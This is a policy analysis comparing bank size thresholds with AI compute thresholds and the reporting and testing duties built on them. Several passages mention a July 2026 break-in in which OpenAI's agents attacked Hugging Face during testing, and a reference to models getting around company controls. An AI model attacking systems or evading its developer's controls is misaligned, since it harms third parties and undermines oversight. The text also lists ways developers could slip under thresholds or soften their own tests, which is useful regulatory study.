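The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) applies the same kind of test to public filings from 2016 to 2023. Before the 2019 rule, banks with between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets were spread fairly evenly across that range. Afterwards, many more had around $90 billion. The cluster below $250 billion was weaker, which makes sense because a bank that enters Category III mostly faces stricter versions of duties it already has. After the duties at $50 billion ended, the cluster below that threshold shrank and banks crossed it about twice as often as before.

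The threshold did not stop banks from growing. Five crossed $100 billion in assets after the rule, compared with four before it. Those numbers are too small to conclude much from, and pandemic deposits and inflation were increasing banks' assets at the same time.

### Slowing down, then jumping

*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) describes how banks manage their size around the $10 billion asset threshold. As they approach it, they take in new deposits more slowly, buy fewer securities and earn a lower return on their assets. They then cross it in one step by buying another bank, which spreads the new costs over a larger business. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

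A banking group can't escape by dividing itself into several smaller banks, because the rules add up the whole group's assets.

Researchers disagree about whether borrowers suffer when banks try to stay below a threshold. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their lending more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Ballew and colleagues found no such change in small-business lending or loan rates, and concluded that banks mainly held back on securities. When Ballew and colleagues compared each bank only with itself over time, their estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

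### Does clustering mean more risk?

Clustering shows that some banks would rather give up growth than take on the duties, but not that those banks are more dangerous. Bouwman and colleagues found that banks just below the thresholds also grew their risk-weighted assets more slowly. This measure counts each asset by how risky regulators consider it, so an ordinary business loan counts in full and cash not at all. A bank that stays smaller would also do less damage if it failed. Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor quoted by Liberty Street Economics, compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on size. Some clustering means the rules are working if regulators want fewer very large banks.

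Crossing the threshold through acquisitions is more worrying. Ballew and colleagues found that banks speeding up their growth this way bought larger and riskier targets. A bank may therefore cross the threshold just as it takes on the target's bad loans.

In *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) studied what banks do once the duties are lifted. They compared 20 banking groups with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, which the 2018 law had released, with 71 smaller groups, using data from 2015 to early 2020. After the law passed, risk-weighted assets grew about 8 percentage points a year faster at the released groups than at the smaller groups. The released groups' share prices also became more volatile, and their capital ratios weakened.

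Some of that increase could be ordinary growth, since making more loans of the same kind also adds risk-weighted assets. But the researchers also found a shift towards riskier assets, which growth alone would not produce. The evidence from overdue loans is weaker, because only one of two measures rose, and that rise was marginal. The smaller groups were an imperfect comparison because the 2018 law had also freed them from running their own stress tests, which probably makes the measured difference too small. *Fed ‘tailoring’ led to larger, less capitalised regional US banks*, an analysis from Risk.net, describes several released lenders whose balance sheets grew while their capital ratios fell.

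These 20 groups had already crossed the old threshold, so their behaviour is evidence that the duties restrained risk, but it is little evidence about the banks that stayed below the threshold to avoid those duties. Risk-weighted assets would also not have reflected much of the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, because US government bonds have a risk weight of zero however far their price might fall.

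### New York Community Bancorp

New York Community Bancorp, a lender based on Long Island, crossed $100 billion in assets sooner than it expected. It bought Flagstar Bank in late 2022 and ended that year with $90.1 billion. Soon afterwards, it began preparing for the large-bank rules. In March 2023 it bought much of the failed Signature Bank from the government, and by December it had $116.3 billion.

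On 31 January 2024 New York Community Bancorp (2024) reported a quarterly loss of $252 million after setting aside $552 million for bad loans, up from $62 million the quarter before. Its chief executive, Thomas Cangemi, said the bank had crossed the threshold "sooner than anticipated" and had sped up the changes a Category IV bank needs. Its first capital plan was due in April. The bank cut its quarterly dividend from 17 cents a share to 5 cents to build up capital. Its shares fell 37% that day, according to American Banker's *New York Community's shares sink 37% amid real estate stress*.

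The threshold explains the bank's extra borrowing better than its larger reserve for bad loans. The bank had borrowed another $6.7 billion from wholesale lenders to hold more cash before the liquidity rules applied, and it said such steps were the main reason its interest margin fell from 3.27% to 2.82%. But Category IV rules don't set a minimum reserve for bad loans. The bank said the larger reserve brought it closer to its new peers, and also cited weak office properties and apartment buildings whose owners faced higher interest rates. Two property loans accounted for most of the $185 million it wrote off. The bank already had the bad loans, but crossing the threshold affected when and how abruptly it dealt with its problems.

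Other banks, such as First Citizens, have managed a sudden crossing better. It passed $100 billion through a merger and $200 billion by buying most of Silicon Valley Bank. S&P Global (2024) reported that an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods called First Citizens "very different" from New York Community because it had spare capital and cash. The investment bank also found that profitability tends to drop when banks first cross $100 billion and then recovers as they grow.

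New York Community, now called Flagstar, has since shrunk below the threshold, to $87.5 billion in assets at the end of 2025. Flagstar attributes the fall to cutting its property lending and reducing its debts. That is plausible, since the bank intends to pass $100 billion again in 2027, according to Banking Dive. In a count of banks by size, though, it would look like a bank avoiding the duties.

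Flagstar has also found a way to avoid some duties without staying small. In October 2025 it merged its holding company into the bank, which took it out of the Federal Reserve's supervision and stress tests, though the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency still supervises it. Sagalow (2025) reported for S&P Global that the company expected to save $15 million a year. Like Signature, Flagstar will be outside the Federal Reserve's categories when it passes $100 billion again, because it has no holding company. Few banks are likely to copy the move, because a group needs a holding company for businesses such as securities dealing.

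### What an AI developer could do

A developer could keep a training run just under the threshold. If it had planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it could cut the training text by a tenth and finish at 0.99 × 10^26. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the model would score about 0.02 points lower, an amount the frontier gains in roughly twelve days. Cutting a run from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 would lower the score by nearly 0.2 points, or about four months of progress. As with banks, the further above the threshold a developer would otherwise be, the more it gives up by staying below.

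How much a company gains by keeping a model below the state compute threshold depends on what else it has trained. A large developer that already has a model above the threshold avoids only the duties tied to the new model. A company with high revenue gains much more if the new model would have been its first above the threshold.

A developer could also stay below the state threshold by dividing the work among several models, because that threshold applies to each model, while an asset threshold applies to the whole company. Instead of training one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, the developer could train four specialists with 0.75 × 10^26 each, for example in programming, biology, mathematics and writing, and add software that sends each question to the right one. Quality would suffer, because every specialist would have to learn the same basic language and reasoning with fewer operations.

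A developer could also choose a favourable method of counting. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for four weeks perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations at 50% of their peak speed, which is above the EU's threshold, but 0.96 × 10^25 at 40%, which is below it. The difference between the two figures is within the 30% margin the European Commission allows, and an outsider could not tell which was right without the developer's logs.

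The closest documented example comes from Nvidia, which makes AI chips. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. It did this openly, and the rule allowed it. A year later the government dropped the data-speed test, which brought the A800 under the restrictions. Nvidia had a far larger incentive than any developer has under the AI reporting laws, because it would otherwise have lost sales in a major market.

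### Avoidance or efficiency?

The number of 2026 Claude models below 10^26 operations is not evidence that Anthropic is deliberately staying below the threshold, because a developer that can get the same model with a third of the compute will do so whether or not a law exists.

If developers were limiting compute to avoid the duties rather than for efficiency, their models would bunch just below the threshold, because using even less compute would make the models worse for no legal benefit. Anthropic said many of its models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, which fits efficiency better, as does its proposal for a federal threshold of 10^25. This doesn't rule out a legal motive for any single model, and Anthropic has not published the figures for individual models that would help settle the question.

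Other signs of avoidance could include ending a training run early although the model was still improving and the chips were available, or splitting a model into parts that work worse than the whole. Internal messages about the law would be stronger evidence. Regulators would need such evidence to punish a developer, but the public faces the same risk whether or not the developer meant to avoid the threshold.

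### Who can check the number?

| | Total assets | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who calculates it | The banking group, from its accounts | The developer, from its own records or a formula |
| Who checks it | Outside auditors every year, and bank examiners | No AI law in force requires an outside audit of the figure |
| Who can see it | Anyone, every quarter | Usually only the developer, unless it publishes the figure or a regulator obtains it |
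| What a firm below the main threshold files | The same quarterly return, from $3 billion upwards | Nothing routine under the state laws; in the EU, documentation if the AI Office asks |

The last row matters most for detecting avoidance. A banking group with $95 billion in assets has filed public returns since it was a small fraction of that size, so supervisors can see whether it stops growing just short of $100 billion. California has no such record of a developer that stops at 0.95 × 10^26 operations, so it doesn't know which companies are just below its threshold of 10^26.

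Banks can manipulate their size figures. Alvero and colleagues note that different rules measure size differently. The annual stress test used average assets over four quarters, while the limit on debit-card fees depends on assets at the end of the calendar year. A bank slightly over $10 billion could therefore avoid the fee limit by selling some bonds in December and buying them back in January. But its quarterly figures would be public, so anyone could see the dip.

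When an AI developer owns its data centres, there are no chip-rental records of its training runs. Where rental records do exist, they don't show which chip-hours went into the finished model and which went into experiments.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to show whether developers cluster just below a threshold. Researchers needed accurate figures to find clustering among banks, because even the largest bank that held back to stay below $10 billion would otherwise have been only about 10% above it. If ten developers each stopped at 0.95 × 10^26 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26, and outsiders' estimates were off by up to a factor of two, the estimates could range from about 0.5 to 1.9 × 10^26. The models would then appear to be spread across both sides of the threshold.

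## What can be added to a single threshold, or replace it?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face call for different remedies. SVB's total assets did not reveal its uninsured deposits and long-term bonds, so a better indicator could have brought it under stricter rules sooner. OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in because nobody was hurt, and better criteria for which models or companies to cover would not have changed that.

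### Several indicators instead of one

The 2019 tailoring rule already adds four indicators to total assets, and a bank moves to a stricter category if any of them averages $75 billion or more over four quarters. None of the four moved SVB out of Category IV, where it stayed from June 2021 until it failed.

| Indicator | What is known about SVB |
|---|---|
| Nonbank assets | At most about $4 billion, because the bank held over 98% of the group's assets |
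| Cross-border activity | Above $10 billion in 2020 on an older measure, but below $75 billion |
| Short-term wholesale funding | Apparently above $50 billion by the end, the level that triggers the 70% liquidity coverage ratio, but below $75 billion |
| Off-balance-sheet exposure | Below $75 billion |

The wholesale funding indicator was probably the most relevant of these to SVB. It counts only a fraction of an ordinary company's deposit because regulators expect financial firms to withdraw first, but ordinary companies also ran on SVB.

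An indicator based on uninsured deposits would have worked much better. SVB's customers withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days, so the bank had at least that much in deposits. If 94% of deposits were uninsured, that was more than $130 billion. SVB was almost as large at the end of 2021 as when it failed, so a $75 billion threshold for uninsured deposits would very probably have put it in Category III by then.

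The move would have achieved less than one might expect. Category III banks with less than $75 billion in wholesale funding must meet 85% of the full liquidity coverage ratio. On the Federal Reserve's estimates, SVB would have failed that test in September 2022, with 86% of the liquid assets required (73 ÷ 0.85), passed it in December with 107%, and missed it by less than $2 billion in February 2023, with 98%.

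Asset growth would have been an earlier signal at SVB than unrealised losses, which would have shown little in 2021 because interest rates had not yet risen. SVB's assets grew by about 31% a year from the start of 2018 to the end of 2020, and by about 85% in 2021. A trigger set at 25% annual growth would exclude most ordinary banks but include many mergers. It would have included both New York Community Bancorp, which grew 29% in 2023 and then ran into trouble, and First Citizens, which grew even faster and coped well.

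The right indicator is easy to pick after a failure. The 2019 rule reflects the crisis of 2008, and a rule written around SVB might similarly miss the next bank to fail. Still, uninsured deposits have one lasting advantage over size as an indicator. A bank can reduce them by spreading customers' money across several banks so that insurance covers more of it, which also makes a run less likely.

The EU's AI Act lists indicators that the European Commission must consider when it designates a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute or training cost, according to Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). The recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds the number of business and end users and the types of input and output.

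*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes separate thresholds for a project's cost and its compute, so a developer that cut its operation count with expensive data and many experiments could still cross the cost threshold. It would count everything a developer spends on the project, including abandoned branches and repeated computations, so that developers couldn't omit large parts of their work. It would exclude open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society.

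The effect of adding another indicator depends on whether the law joins it to the first with "or" or "and". The 2019 bank rule joins its extra indicators with "or", so each one brings in more banks. California's SB 53 uses "and" for its heavier duties, so its revenue test can only remove companies. Lawmakers who worry that a threshold covers too few companies need "or", but most of the tests added to compute thresholds use "and".

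### Designation below the threshold

The Federal Reserve can designate banking groups with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets for stricter rules. In 2019 it used this power to write the rules for Category IV as a whole. But there is no well-known case of it singling out one bank by order.

Such an order was unlikely in SVB's case. The power did not apply to the bank until December 2020, when its assets passed $100 billion. Examiners still gave SVB the top rating for liquidity in May 2021 and later hesitated even to lower its ratings, so they would hardly have asked for an exceptional order. Designation can correct a bad threshold only if officials recognise the danger and are willing to act.

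US regulators have more experience designating individual firms outside banking. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a council of regulators can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife won a court case against its designation in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three. Designation gives a firm more to challenge than a numerical threshold does, because the firm can dispute the regulators' reasoning.

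The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the 10^25 threshold. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new, detailed reasons, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

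The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model below the threshold. In February 2026 it gave lower priority to rules on the criteria for designation, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can still designate a model using the criteria listed in the Act, but without more detailed rules, providers have less idea of what would lead it to do so.

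The Commission also cannot designate models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model (on artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes them. One of the two models behind OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so the Commission could not have designated it in July.

An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly. The change protects companies from sudden changes to the rules, but leaves the state no quick way to cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

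### Company-based triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. A law could instead count only spending on compute.

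They mainly argue that companies change more slowly than models. A new training method can make a compute count misleading within months, but a developer that spends $5 billion a year will probably still be large next year. Legislators without technical training can also understand company spending more easily than they can decide whether a restarted training run counts twice.

Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, or run hundreds of small models together. It might own a capable agent that lacks information about making pathogens and a weaker model that has it, which are dangerous when used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where a lapse inside a firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug maker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it has shipped.

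The Hugging Face break-in supports the argument for a company-based trigger. Hundreds of agents built on two models took part, and such a trigger would cover both models regardless of how much compute each had used. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, five times the proposed threshold.

But total assets are already a company-based trigger, and SVB escaped it for years. Research spending could fail in a similar way. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai have research computing budgets of $141 million and $216 million, so their research spending would probably be well below a $1 billion threshold even if one of them trained a dangerous model.

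A spending test can also lead to accounting disputes. The sample wording covers work meant to produce models with broad, human-like reasoning. A large technology company could label part of that work as improving its search engine or advertising. Auditors already check total research spending at listed companies, but they don't normally certify how much of it was spent on frontier AI.

Some proposals combine a company test with a compute threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with models trained with more than 10^26 operations and then sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

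| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework and an annual audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

A company must meet both money tests. Company B in the earlier example, with $50 million in yearly revenue and a $140 million training run, would probably pass the revenue test but fail the spending test. Company A would not enter either tier, because its model used only 3 × 10^25 operations. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. When reviewing the thresholds, the department would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though such improvements are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

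### Triggers based on tested capability

The most direct trigger would be what a model can do. A law could require extra security once tests show that a model can break into well-defended computers without human help, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. OpenAI's safety rules work partly this way. In August 2026 the company said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

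However, someone has to test the model before a duty based on dangerous abilities can apply. If a developer takes on duties only when it finds such an ability, it has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public gets most of what it knows about the risks from developers. They add that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which test results should cause alarm.

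A firm that runs its own test can also make the test easier to pass, as SVB's managers did with their liquidity test. An AI developer could give a model too little time, leave out useful tools or choose easy tasks. Independent testing would reduce this problem, but a law that requires it for every developer needs a rule for which developers to test first.

AI practitioners disagree about whether to keep compute thresholds. Joshua Achiam has argued against them, while Yonadav Shavit wants to keep them because they protect small models from rules meant for the largest ones.

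Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, makes a more detailed case for keeping them. It argues that without a first filter, regulators would have to require costly tests of every new model, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Like Heim and Koessler, it proposes basing any restrictions on the test results.

A rough calculation supports the point about cost. Suppose a full set of tests for dangerous abilities costs $300,000, an invented figure. Testing the 324 models that Epoch AI thought were probably above 10^23 operations in 2025 would cost about $97 million. Testing the 30 or so it expected to be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 would cost about $9 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the hardware for a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so the smallest developers would spend over four times as much on testing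 as on training.

The case against the filter has grown stronger since 2024. The article assumed that new dangers would appear first in the models trained with the most compute, though it acknowledged that OpenAI's o1 had begun to weaken that link. Anthropic has since trained Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is a good reason to lower the threshold or add a spending test, but a weaker reason to test every model, because even these models came from one of the world's best-funded developers.

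A duty triggered by test results can also start too late. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any such duty would have begun. Some duties, such as keeping the test environment secure and watching what agents do in it, therefore have to apply before anyone knows how capable the model is.

### A short report from everyone

Every insured US bank files a call report, so the thresholds mainly decide how much a bank reports and how strictly officials supervise it.

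AI law has nothing comparable. SB 53 requires its short transparency report only from developers above the compute threshold. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* lists the report's seven basic items, which do not include the model's training compute or test results. Requiring the report from smaller developers would therefore not show a regulator which of them are close to the threshold.

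On a more useful form, every developer above a low threshold, such as 10^23 operations, would report its total compute, how it divided that compute between pre-training and later stages, its best results on a few standard tests, and any incidents. If 1,000 developers each spent 20 hours a year on the form, the total would be 20,000 hours, about a tenth of the 205,600 hours the Federal Reserve expected its 2019 rule to add to liquidity reporting.

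California's November 2026 recommendations would require much more than a short report. According to the Governor of California, the state would set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

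Two laws Newsom had already signed could help supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

"All AI companies" could include a two-person firm that adapts an open model to sort invoices, and independent testing at every stage could cost that firm more than the product earns. A basic form with an incident report would be reasonable for such a company. The heavier standards still need some threshold, so a universal baseline makes choosing the right number less important but still necessary.

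SVB also shows the limits of reporting, because its examiners had the returns but planned little time to review its liquidity. A state agency that receives 1,000 AI reports will need staff who can identify the few that matter.

### Duties that begin before the threshold

A bank that grows slowly has years to prepare for stricter rules and does little harm by waiting. SVB almost doubled in size between first passing $100 billion and having to hold a liquidity buffer. One remedy is to start some duties early for fast growers, at a level that depends on growth:

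starting level = threshold ÷ (1 + g)^h

Here g is the bank's yearly growth and h is the number of years of notice that supervisors want. With a $100 billion threshold and 18 months' notice, the results are:

| Yearly growth | Early duties begin at |
|---|---|
| 5% | $93 billion |
| 31% (SVB's average from 2018 to 2020) | $67 billion |
| 85% (SVB in 2021) | $40 billion |

The duties would have started well before SVB entered Category IV in June 2021. With steady growth, the bank would have reached $67 billion in early 2019, but it grew more slowly at first and much faster in 2020, so it reached that size later. Supervisors could have required monthly liquidity reports and internal stress tests while the bank was still investing most of its new deposits.

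The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that officials did not want to appear to apply the enhanced standards early, and a clear rule would also have solved that problem. But a bank whose deposits grew for only one unusual year would pay for systems it might never need, and the early level would become another threshold for banks to stay below.

Training compute is easier to anticipate because developers plan their runs. The EU already requires providers to give notice once they learn that a model will cross its threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test also includes spending a company plans for the current year.

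Revenue tests can also register growth sooner. Under SB 53, the start-up that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. The U.S. House bill would recalculate a developer's revenue over the previous 36 months on the first day of every month. If California checked its $500 million figure the same way, and the start-up earned its 2027 revenue evenly through the year, the heavier duties would begin on 1 April 2027.

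In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to apply earlier in a model's life. The company wants reports on models still in training or evaluation, and it wants developers to monitor those models for potentially serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls. OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law, according to Constantin, and it had lobbied against the bill the year before.

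The request may also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, says competitors may not be able to absorb the costs as easily as a large company can. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These costs are a reason to limit the expensive duties to large developers, but they don't count against the request as a whole, because OpenAI's unreleased model attacked another company while the law barely addressed models at that stage.

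### The California bills of December 2026

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. Both Newsom and governor-elect Xavier Becerra support new rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would change SB 53's scope the most. Washenko reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) that it would cover more companies and more of the development process.

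| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Loss of control without injury | Not reportable | Would cover the incidents of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
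| Outside oversight of large developers | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state and based at the company |

The new compute figure comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and most of the rest comes from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, rather than only describe any assessments they chose to make. The state's emergency office could issue orders to contain an incident.

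AB 1 would fix the two gaps in the earlier example. Company A's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would be above the threshold. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be covered too. Company B earned only $50 million, but it would probably count as a large developer because its training run alone cost about $140 million. The switch from revenue to spending is the better of the two changes because it can cover companies that spend far more than they earn.

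As training methods improve, the lower compute figure will need review sooner than the spending test. The bill is also narrower than the state's November recommendations, which included baseline standards for all AI companies. Ziosi and colleagues had listed which companies to cover among the design decisions that would shape California's approach for years.

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they use their computing power. The reports would show how much goes to research, reducing risk and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. They would reveal much of the experimental work that a compute count for each model leaves out. The bill would also let the state limit compute for building more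 capable systems, which is a much larger step than requiring reports.

Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27 and says the bill could slow AI progress considerably. Some OpenAI employees have backed both bills. Neither is law, and neither would normally take effect before 2028, so the existing definition of an incident is likely to last at least another year.

### The options tested on both cases

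The table below shows whether each option would have put SVB under stricter duties during 2021 than it actually had, and whether it would have covered both models behind OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Except where noted, covering the models would not by itself have made the break-in reportable.

| Option | SVB in 2021 | OpenAI's models in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several indicators | No with the four in the 2019 rule; very probably with uninsured deposits or growth | Yes, if the developer's research spending were enough on its own |
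| Designation | Legally possible, but unlikely while examiners rated its liquidity so highly | Not both in the EU, because one was unreleased |
| Company-based trigger | No, because total assets already were one | Yes |
| Tested capability | Doubtful, since stress tests assumed low interest rates and the bank could adjust its own tests | Too late, because the attack happened during the test |
| Short report from everyone | No, because SVB already filed one | Yes, and the break-in would be reportable if the form asked about incidents without injury |
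| Duties before the threshold | Yes, for fast growers | Yes, if they applied during training and evaluation |
| AB 1 | Does not apply to banks | Yes, and the break-in would be reportable, according to the bill's author |
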